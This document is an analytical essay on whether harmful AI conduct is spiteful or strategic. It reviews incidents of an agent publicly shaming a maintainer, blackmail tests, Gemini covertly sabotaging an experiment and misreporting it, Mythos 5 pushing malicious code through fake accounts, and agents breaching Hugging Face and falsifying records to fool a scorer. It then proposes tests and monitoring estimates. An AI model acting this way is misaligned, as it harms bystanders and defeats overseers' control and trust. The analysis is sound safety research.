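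Uncertainty about whether an agent acted autonomously carries over to any verdict about its motive. If there is a 75 percent chance that it did, and a reviewer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an autonomous agent's post was at least partly expressive, the chance that this was expressive harm originating with an AI is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45 percent. If the agent did not act autonomously, the motive to look for is mostly a person's.

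### The personality file

OpenClaw agents start each session by reading SOUL.md, a file that describes the agent's character and that the agent can edit. The version that MJ Rathbun's operator published describes the agent as a "scientific programming God". It includes instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out", champion free speech and not "stand down" if it is right, but also not to be an asshole.

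Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, and it doesn't tell the agent to retaliate. But it describes a character who would take rejection badly, and if training and instructions both work by selecting a character, a few such lines could greatly affect the agent's behavior. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. The agent may have added them itself, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

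Like a training record, the file doesn't show the motive for the attack. A combative character might shame a maintainer to get its code accepted or just because it enjoys the fight.

### Strategy or display

The agent's job was to get fixes into scientific software. Judged by that goal, it had several options after the rejection.

| Option | Possible gain | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Shambaugh to explain | A reversal, or a task open to AI agents | Almost none |
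| Appeal to the other maintainers | A reversal | Little |
| Move on to another project | A different fix accepted | The work already done |
| Criticise the policy without attacking him | Support for AI contributors | Some ill will |
| Attack him by name | Pressure on him and wider support | A ban, and distrust from other projects |

On the strategic reading, the agent chose the last option to shame Shambaugh into accepting the code. Shambaugh calls this an attempt to "bully its way into your software", and Lynch and colleagues also describe it as coercion. The agent's log supports this reading. The next steps it listed were to see whether he responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to "build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent also put the link where he and his colleagues would see it, which makes sense as pressure.

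The plan also had some chance of working. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. He adds that the maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code anyway. That doesn't count against the strategic reading, because the agent didn't know it when it wrote the post.

The order of events is harder to explain as strategy. The agent went straight to the most drastic option and left the appeal for later. Publishing first also gave away most of its leverage. Coercion normally comes with a condition, but the log contains no sign that the agent planned to take the post down if Shambaugh relented, and the agent listed making the post "a permanent public record" among the things it had done. In a similar but more severe case, strong anger steering led Claude to expose an executive's affair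 instead of using it as a threat. However, shame can still put pressure on someone after publication, and the agent may have planned badly.

The post also went further than the dispute required. The two speed-up figures were enough to argue for equal treatment, but the post added a theory that Shambaugh feared losing his value as a programmer. The log's lessons include "Fight back" and a warning not to accept discrimination quietly, which sound more like a grievance than a plan.

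A reviewer should be careful with that language, because the log was a public blog post. Many programmers denounce gatekeepers as unfair online, and the agent may have been imitating them. Publishing the post wasn't in itself an escalation, since the operator had told the agent to blog about its work.

The remaining evidence is inconclusive. Shambaugh had rejected the agent and was also an obstacle to its goal, so it could have targeted him in reaction to provocation or as a strategy. The agent apologised, went back to submitting code and attacked nobody else, which counts against a lasting wish to make him suffer. But the apology may have been partly a response to the bad reaction or the operator's advice, and the attack stayed online afterwards.

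If the agent acted alone, the linked comment was probably instrumental and the personal passages were probably a hostile display, with no good evidence that the passages served any further aim. Confidence in this reading should be low. The operator's messages or the agent's private reasoning could overturn it, as could reruns with the same personality file and a rejection that the agent knew was final.

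### A short series of other cases

The same procedure gives these verdicts for six other cases.

| Case | Likely verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's threats to a student, 2023 | Expressive display, worded as a deterrent | Low |
| Gemini's message telling a student to die, 2024 | Expressive display, or no aim | Low |
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | Instrumental | High |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage of a simulated experiment, 2026 | Instrumental | Moderate |
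| Mythos 5's attack on a software project, July 2026 | Instrumental | Fairly high |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Instrumental | High |

In February 2023 a student, Marvin von Hagen, published the confidential instructions of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, a system far less capable than current models. When he asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it called him a threat and said it wouldn't harm him unless he harmed it first. It also threatened to expose his personal information and ruin his job prospects. The threats resemble deterrence, but the chatbot could only search the web and write replies, so it had no way to carry them out. It also would not remember him in the next conversation. Microsoft blamed long conversations for much of the chatbot's odd behaviour and limited their length.

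In November 2024, Google's Gemini was helping a graduate student in Michigan with homework about older adults when it told him that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. He hadn't provoked it, and the message served no task. Google called the reply nonsensical and said it broke the company's policies. The message looks less like a malfunction because it was fluent and addressed a human reader. But it was a single message with no related behavior before or after it, so there is hardly any sequence of actions to code for motive.

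The blackmail tests that Anthropic published in 2025, which Lynch and colleagues follow up, are much easier to code for motive. The model made its threat before the shutdown, to someone who could prevent the shutdown, and the threat would have been useless once the decision was final. All of this fits a system trying to stay in service.

Lynch and colleagues' newer simulations include a case that could be read as retaliation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was working on a fictional research project and objected to an experiment that would stop a model from withdrawing its consent. The project lead overruled Gemini and restricted where it could post messages. Gemini then secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported that it had run normally. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them.

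Gemini's aim seems to have been to protect the other model. The timing suggests a grudge against the project lead, but Gemini disabled only the part of the experiment it had objected to and did nothing to her personally. Secrecy served its aim, because it had reasoned that if it cancelled the run openly, the team would restart it.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the testers had also given it real internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious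 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 pressured this maintainer only as a way to reach the data. It used the fake accounts to get the code accepted, and the pressure was useful only until the maintainer decided. The MJ Rathbun case is similar in that both systems pressured a volunteer to accept code, but Mythos 5 had no grievance against the maintainer.

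Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute was at first unsure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. To investigate, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident without internet access in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even after 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. Adding a further section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

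Although the model carried on despite such evidence, its excuses suggest that it wasn't trying to hurt anyone. It often argued that the maintainer was simulated, for instance because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, and they call this motivated reasoning. Believing that the maintainer was imaginary would be convenient for a system that wanted to finish its task, but of no use to one that wanted a person to suffer.

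The replays also show that a reviewer can learn little by asking a model about its conduct afterwards. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacks came with any explicit reasoning about harm. Most of the other attacks probably resulted from inattention to the victim, which is dangerous but different from spite.

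### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed published study of motive is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It examines OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

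About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning about the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and out of scope, but they were also generally inclined to help their peers.

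Several of the agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. A reviewer who relied on the usual signs would mistake this for expressive harm, because indifference to one's own losses is one of those signs. But the experiments gave the other agents information about how to cheat. A reviewer who looked at one agent alone would miss this benefit, so the list of possible gains has to include gains to other agents.

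Rebuilding the sequence was also difficult because the agents were trying to falsify the record. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some successful falsification, though only on a small scale. Where the agents explained why, they meant to fool the scorer, not the investigators. They showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, which makes it somewhat more useful as evidence here than in most cases.

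### What system cards report

System cards are a natural place to look for cruelty without a task reason, because developers can test a model far more widely than outsiders can. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes serious misconduct, mostly by earlier versions of the model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* recounts an incident in which the model accidentally saw answers it wasn't supposed to use. It submitted a leaked figure anyway and widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. As it did so, the model showed internal activity associated with avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that such behaviour came from attempts to solve users' tasks by unwanted means, not from hidden goals.

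That judgement supports reading the incidents it covers as instrumental. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds Anthropic's warning that reckless and deceptive behaviour had not disappeared from the final version. But recklessness and deception are different from hostility, and a developer looking for them may not count a needlessly cruel message. Marks and colleagues' remark about resentment in Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to a direct report of hostility, but it was an impression and included no rate.

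Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all already known. It found no others as severe.

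The first stage screened for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that humiliated a colleague in a closed simulation. Four in 481 million is therefore not the rate of expressive harm. A card would be more useful for a threat model if it gave the number of conversations searched for hostility, the number of hostile replies that served no task, and how many of those followed a provocation.

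### Why published cases can mislead

People are much more likely to publish a chatbot's death wish than a dull act of sabotage. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 instrumental harms and 10 expressive ones in a year, and that 1 percent of the first kind and half of the second become public. The public record will then contain 10 instrumental cases and 5 expressive ones, so expressive harms will make up a third of the record but only about 1 percent of all the harms. A company's internal records can have the opposite bias if its monitoring looks for hacking and cheating but never for spite. Nobody knows the total number of conversations that could have gone wrong in either case, so a list of incidents can show what is possible but not how often it happens.

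Red-team records have a similar problem, because testers look for failures. Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until they found striking behaviour, and they warn that their rates aren't fit for ranking models. A model may also be acting a part for the test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that its situation might be a test, though it sabotaged the experiment at about the same rate in the other eight. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said so while attacking real people. This is sound advice for judging danger but helps less with identifying motive, because a model that plays a villain for a tester may cause the same harm as one that wants its victim to suffer.

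Investigators may be most tempted to rely on a model's written reasoning, but it can be incomplete. IST describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but left this out of its written notes. Hostility might also be missing from written reasoning, as desperation sometimes was when Claude cheated on programming tasks.

Outsiders also lack the material needed to trace a motive to its source. The Decoder reports that METR wants incident investigations to establish how an agent's reasoning changed over time and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

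### Language models as coders

No team of people can read millions of transcripts, so companies will use language models to code them for motive. These models have their own bias about motive. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave models stories about whistleblowing that people had judged in an earlier study. In one, an employee learns that colleagues have misled customers, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the company, the regulator or a newspaper. The model then completed a sentence about why the employee had acted that way.

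Across the four versions of the story, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with 0 to 1 percent of answers from Google's Gemma 4 12B. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised Gemma's figure to between 55 and 93 percent, while a neutral sentence of the same length left it at 7 percent or less. In a related story about a doctor, four Claude models and five models from other developers also gave a whistleblower lower ratings for malice than people did.

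Wu and Shi then tested whether Gemma's internal activity represented malice that its answers didn't mention. They trained a probe, a simple tool that detects a particular meaning in a network's internal activity, on short texts that stated a character's motive. On their scale, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite.

| Motive, when the doctor reported internally | Internal reading | Model's rating |
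|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |

Gemma's ratings of intent to harm were statistically indistinguishable from the probe's, so the probe detected no suspicion that Gemma left unreported. For duty, Gemma reported considerably more than the probe found. Telling a model coder to be frank might therefore reduce its exaggeration of good motives without helping it detect bad ones. Steering Gemma towards malice raised its ratings of intent to harm to the human level, but also raised its ratings of self-interest and concern for others.

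The study compares models with people, and people can be wrong too. Some people see hostility where there is none, as Huesmann and Guerra thought aggressive children do. Every character in the study was human, and models may judge an AI agent differently. Wu and Shi examined the internals of only one fairly small model.

Even so, the pattern suggests which records a model coder is likely to miss. The MJ Rathbun log includes a rejection and a heading that reads "Counterattack", so the grudge is explicit. The furniture company's agent wrote polite, damaging messages to a haulier's customers, but the insult that provoked it was in a different conversation. A model that saw only the messages might well conclude that the agent was warning customers out of duty. A company should therefore give the coder the whole sequence, including any earlier provocation. That may not be enough, because nobody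 has tested whether people who knew about the grudge would have named malice as often as Gemma did.

Models are better suited to some other parts of the work. Wu and Shi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 sort the human answers by motive, and its results correlated at 0.91 with those of the original researchers. That was easier than inferring motives from conduct, because people had stated theirs in words. A model could also put a long log in order, list the options an agent had and find every place where the agent gave a reason.

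Refusals need their own category. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research his case, they often ended the conversation early, which he attributed to their safety filters. If a coder drops the most hostile records and the company counts only the rest, the result will look better than it should.

People should also read a random sample of the records that the model passed as harmless. Suppose a model codes 10,000 records and labels 20 as expressive. Two human coders then read 500 of the remaining 9,980 and find 5 more. That is 1 percent of the sample, which implies that the model missed about 100 cases. Because this estimate rests on only five cases, the true number could easily be half or twice that, but the model's count of 20 would still be far too low.

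## Designing a test that separates spite from strategy

The records of the MJ Rathbun case couldn't show whether the agent wanted its code accepted or wanted Shambaugh to suffer. An experiment can separate these motives by removing everything the agent could gain and checking whether the harm stops. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks researchers still need good tests for spite and a clearer idea of what would count as strong evidence.

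### Removing the payoff

The core design uses three versions of a situation in which someone provokes the system and the system then has a chance to hurt that person.

- **Harm pays.** The furniture company's agent has to book lorries from the rude dispatcher again next week, and a complaint to his employer would make him keep his word.
- **Harm pays nothing.** All the loads are booked, the company will never use the haulier again, and nobody will find out who sent the complaint.
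- **Harm has a cost.** There is still nothing to gain, but sending the complaint uses up money from a budget that the agent has to stay within.

Testers can easily overlook a payoff. The agent might gain from an audience, from outranking a rival, or from a grader who likes toughness. It might also be helping other copies of itself, as the agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Testers should therefore ask what each option would achieve, but they should ask separate copies of the agent, because asking the copy that makes the choice could influence its decision.

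| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The system harms only when harm pays | Strategy |
| It harms without a payoff, but stops when there is a small cost | Habit, weak spite or a payoff the testers missed |
| It pays to harm those who provoked it and leaves others alone | Vengeful spite, or a rule about punishing wrongdoers |
| It pays to harm anyone | General spite or confusion |
| It harms itself as readily as others | Malfunction |

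Varying how much the agent must give up to cause harm also measures how strong its spite is. If an agent will give up 1 point to make somebody else lose 3, but not to make them lose 2, its α in the formula for spite is between a third and a half.

### Habits that look like spite

An agent that learned to punish cheaters in long series of games, where punishment benefited it later, may keep punishing in the last game out of habit. The results would look like spite, even if the agent doesn't care whether the cheater suffers.

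Psychologists can test whether an animal is acting out of habit or pursuing a goal. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for example by feeding the rat until it is full. A rat that was pressing to get the food slows down, while a rat with a strong habit keeps pressing.

The equivalent test for spite is to make the harmful act harmless. The testers could tell the furniture company's agent that the employer deletes all complaints unread. An agent that wants the dispatcher to suffer should then lose interest in complaining or look for another way to hurt him. An agent acting from habit would probably send the complaint anyway. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because practice with final rounds might cure a habit, but a spiteful agent might just find another way to do harm.

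### Rejecting unfair offers

Economists have several games in which people can pay to hurt each other. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) explains that a player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, yet people often reject unfair ones.

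Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, asked models for the lowest offer they would accept out of 100 points, with 100 trials per model. The average was 10 points for GPT-4o, 7 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 22 for DeepSeek-R1. The study had no human group. Its prompt also described future interaction as "uncertain", so a model might have set a higher minimum to get better offers later.

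Players may also reject offers because they dislike inequality. Researchers could test for this by having a random device make the offers. A player who objects to unequal splits should still reject them, but a vengeful player would have no reason to, because there is nobody to punish.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject more unfair offers in a one-shot game, as it does in people. The paper notes that the models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the human experiments.

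*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) had 300 pairs of agents, each with a human profile, play ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40 to 27 percent of the pot. Rejections peaked at 19 percent in the seventh round, then fell to about 2 percent by the end. The drop in rejections would suggest strategy if the agents knew the game was ending, because rejecting an offer in the last round can't lead to a better one.

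### Paying to punish

Li and Shirado also ran two punishment games, in which a model could give up 6 points to take 30 from another player. In one, that player had failed to return the model's generosity. In the other, the player had taken points from somebody else.

| Model | Punished a player who had let it down | Punished a player who had robbed somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% |
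| o1 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 100% |

We would expect vengeful models to punish more when they were the victims, but none did. Although the offences differed, since taking points is worse than keeping them, the results look more like rule enforcement than revenge.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison with people, supports the same conclusion. In it, 1,017 people and the same number of agents from each of four models watched one player divide 30 points with another. The observer could give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Every trial had new players, which removed most of the strategic value of punishment.

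The models punished much more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished 20 percent of the time, 12 times the odds would mean about 75 percent. The models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, and then stayed high. The cost of punishing affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more as that cost rose.

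Ignoring the cost is one sign of expressive harm, but here it could mean that the points had no value to the models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have applied a learned rule that unfairness deserves punishment. The researchers had also given each agent the age, gender and psychological profile of a human participant, so the agents were playing characters.

In a different game, models punished less than people did. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds in which they could contribute to a shared fund. Each player could also spend a token to add one to another player's earnings or remove three. In an earlier human experiment with this design, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. The ratio for the models ranged from 0 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, even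 though punishment could raise later earnings by encouraging contributions. Models therefore look harsher than people in one game and milder in another, so a single game can't measure their general spitefulness.

### Punishing cooperators and burning money

Punishing a generous player is better evidence of spite than punishing a cheat, because no fairness rule requires it. When people do this, they are often retaliating for punishment they received earlier. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, some of the Qwen 2.5 models that punished generous players already did so in the first round, when there was nothing to retaliate for. But the 7-billion-parameter model punished generous players more over the whole game and stingy ones more in the first round. The software also counted any answer it couldn't read as no punishment. These results are too unstable to show malice.

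Money-burning games rule out even more of the other explanations for harm, because a player pays to destroy a stranger's earnings without any provocation. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), human players destroyed 9.65 percent of what they could even when the other person hadn't used a language model. There seems to be no good study of language models playing this game.

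The human baseline is also uncertain. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks a general wish to impose large costs on others is rare, but *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) estimates that about a third of its sample preferred to make anonymous strangers worse off. Many people who would never do serious harm may still like to impose small losses on others in a game.

The closest substitute for models is the points game in *neuralFOMO*. In one version, a model chooses among four options:

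| Option | Model's points | Other model's points | Best choice if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | Below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | Between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | Between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | Above 3/4 |

The ranges come from applying the formula for spite to each option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that heavily penalised its opponent, even when they left it worse off too. But the prompt described a competitive evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so trying to get the biggest lead would also explain choosing D. Repeating the game without a ranking would help separate that motive from spite.

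### The closest test so far

Psychologists also use retaliation tasks. A supposed opponent insults a participant, who then chooses, for example, how loud a blast of noise the opponent will hear. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a similar experiment with the payoff removed.

Researchers had a version of Qwen 2.5 32B choose between two buttons. One permanently deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other did nothing. Without steering, the model never chose deletion in 404 trials. When the researchers steered it with an internal pattern associated with pain, it chose deletion 75 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a random pattern of the same strength. The steered model still answered factual questions as accurately as before.

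The controls suggest that this behavior isn't spite, though it would have looked like spite without them. The steered model chose to delete its own weights just as often as the photos. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the model named the harmful one both times on 52 percent of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm.

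Tagliabue and colleagues also tested provocation without steering, using 140 saved conversations in which a user insulted, manipulated or dismissed the model. The model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials. Repeated trials of one conversation aren't independent, so it is safer to treat this as 140 observations, which would still allow a true rate of up to about 2 percent. They add that a model that won't destroy family photos might still choose a milder revenge.

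### How many runs are enough

Suppose the furniture company tests its agent 200 times with a payoff for retaliation and 200 times without one. The agent retaliates 60 times when it pays and 54 times when it doesn't, or 30 and 27 percent. The 95 percent margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.27 × 0.73/200) ≈ 0.09

The difference is therefore 3 points, give or take about 9. Removing the payoff might have reduced retaliation by as much as 12 points or increased it by up to 6. The company can't conclude that the payoff makes no difference, but most of the retaliation clearly continued without it.

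If the counts were 60 and 6, the difference would be 27 percentage points, give or take about 7. Most of the retaliation would then depend on the payoff, which is strong evidence of strategy. The remaining 6 cases could be spite, habit or error, and the company should read each of them.

With counts of 60 and 54, the company would need about 1,740 runs per version to reduce the margin to 3 points. But more runs wouldn't explain why the agent retaliated 54 times for nothing, so the company should spend much of its effort on controls:

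- The dispatcher cancels politely, or doesn't cancel at all. If the agent still complains about him in 50 of 200 runs, the insult explains very little.
- A random device cancels the booking. *Social Priors* (2026) used a similar control. Models trained to be antisocial sent less to people than models trained to be prosocial, but not to a random device with the same record. They also expected less in return from people, so distrust could explain the difference as well as dislike.
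- The complaint costs money, at several prices.
- The complaint can't hurt the dispatcher.
- The agent can take another action that needs the same effort but harms nobody.

For the 200 runs in each version, it would also be better to write 100 scenarios and run each twice than to write 10 and run each 20 times, because runs of the same scenario will probably give similar results. If the correlation between them is 0.2, 200 runs from 10 scenarios contain about as much information as 42 independent runs, and the margin of error grows from 9 points to about 19.

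### How these tests can fail

If a model recognizes the test, it might behave well because someone is watching, or retaliate because it knows that people do so in famous experiments. New scenarios that don't resemble any published game reduce the second problem. It can also help to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, though a model may recognize a test without saying so.

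The prompt's wording may also unintentionally lead the model to act like a villain. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which people cooperated more when a game was called the "community game" than when the same game was called the "Wall Street game". Liu and colleagues found that asking models to report their emotions made them punish more. Testers should use neutral wording, leave out personas and ask about feelings only after the choice.

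A model may treat the game as fiction, in which neither the points nor the victim matters. The test should therefore require the model to give up something for revenge that it has been shown to try to save elsewhere, such as the time it needs to finish a task. If the model also wastes that time on choices that hurt nobody, spending it on revenge is weak evidence of spite.

A model that misunderstands a game can look malicious. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently misread the payoffs in a Vietnamese version of a game and maximised the penalties it should have minimised. Testers should check that each model understands the rules, and exclude those that don't from every version of the test, not only the versions where they behave badly.

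A model's written answers may not match its behavior. Most of the models in *neuralFOMO* denied being envious when asked directly, but several changed their choices once the situation became competitive. On a questionnaire, Gemini 2.0 Flash called a rival's superiority "infuriating", yet it was the most modest of the eight models when comparing itself with an imaginary sibling. Questionnaire answers like this may only show how a model responds to questions about envy.

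Finally, a model that scores transcripts could be misled by tone, marking a rude refusal as malicious and missing a courteous letter that causes somebody to lose a job. The main measure should be what the system did and whom it hurt, with a separate score for hostile language.

### What a score for evil measures

Researchers often use another model to score answers from 0 to 100 for a trait such as "evil", which was used in the work on persona vectors. The scale is convenient for comparing models, but a high score doesn't identify a motive, however carefully researchers word the scoring instructions. An agent that forges an invoice to meet its budget and one that taunts a grieving user might both score 70, though the forgery is a means to an end and the taunting looks more like delight in pain.

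Some evidence suggests that these traits can change separately. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) found that strengthening antisocial features inside a model increased exploitation and aggression but not deception. The evidence is weak because each setting had only five trials, but it suggests that averaging scores across traits could hide the difference.

The judges need checking too. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, used these trait scores and acknowledge that no people had validated either of their two model judges. Under their original coherence rubric, the judge had to ignore factual accuracy but could give the top score only to answers without hallucinations. They corrected the rubric and rescored 960 answers. The two judges' trait scores were closely correlated (0.89), yet some of the effects changed direction depending on the judge.

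For a threat model, it would be more useful to have separate scores for the severity of the harm, the use of deception, the presence of a further goal and any expressed pleasure in suffering. People should score a sample of the same answers without knowing which version of the test produced them. A high score for pleasure would describe only the text, not the model's motive, so it can't replace a test in which the harm has no payoff.

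### A minimum standard for claiming spite

Before calling a system spiteful, researchers should show all of the following:

1. The system understands that the harm brings no benefit to itself, its task or other copies, and still causes harm clearly more often than in a matched control without the provocation or target that supposedly triggers the spite.
2. It gives up something that it otherwise tries to keep, and it does so less often as the price rises.
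3. It prefers the harmful act to a harmless one that takes the same effort, and loses interest or changes method when the act can no longer hurt the victim.
4. It doesn't harm itself or random targets just as readily, unless the claim is about general spite, in which case only the check on self-harm applies.
5. The result holds across many scenarios and wordings, without a hostile persona or artificial steering, and a second team can reproduce it.

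None of the experiments described here meets this standard. Most of the models in the games also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. A system that meets only the first condition has caused harm without a known payoff, and researchers should describe it that way. A company can restrict such a system without waiting for proof of spite.

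## Estimating how large the harm could become

How tightly a company should restrict a system that might hurt people for nothing depends on how much damage the system could do. Nobody can calculate that figure reliably. Breaking it into parts still helps, because it shows which part people disagree about. For one kind of trigger, such as an insult:

expected harm per day = conversations per day × share that contain the trigger × chance that the trigger produces a hostile act × damage per act

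Suppose an assistant holds a billion conversations a day, one in 100,000 contains the trigger, and one in 100 of those produces a hostile act. The assistant would then commit 100 hostile acts a day, or one per ten million conversations.

The damage per act depends on what the system can reach and how long its motive lasts. If the assistant can only write text, most of the 100 acts will be cruel messages, though a few may reach people who are already desperate. If it can send email, as the furniture company's agent could, some of the acts will cost people their jobs. A grudge may end with the conversation that caused it, but an agent that copies the insult into its saved notes could keep acting on the grudge for weeks.

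Tests before release can't rule out a rate this low. When testers see no hostile acts in *n* independent conversations, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, they would need about 30 million such conversations and a monitor that would detect any hostile act.

### Copies that react together

The example assumes that the triggers are spread evenly over time. Suppose instead that the trigger occurs only once every 1,000 days, when an event such as a faulty update or a news story about a developer deleting its old models puts it into 1 percent of that day's conversations. Ten million conversations then contain the trigger. At the same chance of one in 100, they lead to 100,000 hostile acts in a day, although the long-run average is still 100 a day.

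A team that can investigate 100 incidents a day could not cope with 100,000 in one day. Simultaneous acts can also do more harm together than they would separately. One agent cancelling a delivery to a hospital is a nuisance, but a thousand agents doing so on the same morning could cause deaths. After 999 days without an incident, the company's clean record would be almost useless as evidence about the next day.

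A shared trigger also weakens any safeguard that relies on a second AI system. Suppose a company has one model check another's messages, and each fails in 1 percent of dangerous cases. Both would fail in 1 of every 10,000 dangerous cases if their failures are independent, but could fail in as many as 1 in 100 if the same things trigger both.

Amodei gives two reasons to expect correlated failures. Developers across the industry use similar training methods, and most systems may derive from a very small number of base models. He gives these reasons in response to the suggestion that AI systems could keep one another in check, as people do. He argues that AI systems vary far less than people, and that even a few hostile copies might do great damage with technology that favours the attacker.

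He doesn't say how strong the correlation is, and some evidence suggests it is far from perfect. Emergent misalignment was inconsistent across open models, and a few random tokens could greatly change an answer. Even copies of one model may therefore well react differently to slightly different text. A developer could measure the correlation by giving several models the same provocations and checking whether they fail on the same ones.

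### From one victim to a vast number

The smallest scale of harm is injury to individuals, and there is already evidence of it. Gemini told a student to die, and an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh by name. The number of conversations and each system's permissions limit the total harm.

The next level is a destructive act by a powerful agent, such as an attack on a power grid or the release of a disease. *Agential Risks* points out that a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe only when combined with an agent who would use it, by mistake or on purpose. That combination is rare among people. Amodei's examples include the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001. None of his examples involved a contagious disease, which he thinks was beyond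 the attackers' ability.

Amodei fears that AI will give this ability to malicious people who now lack it. A hostile AI system wouldn't need such a person, because a model presumably keeps most of its skills whichever persona it adopts. It would still need access to a laboratory or a control system, so the estimate at this level depends mostly on access.

The largest harm that researchers discuss is a suffering risk, or s-risk. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, uses the term for suffering on an astronomical scale, several orders of magnitude more than exists today, so even factory farming doesn't qualify. He calls an s-risk incidental if the suffering is a by-product of something else, natural if no powerful agent is involved, and agential if an agent intends it.

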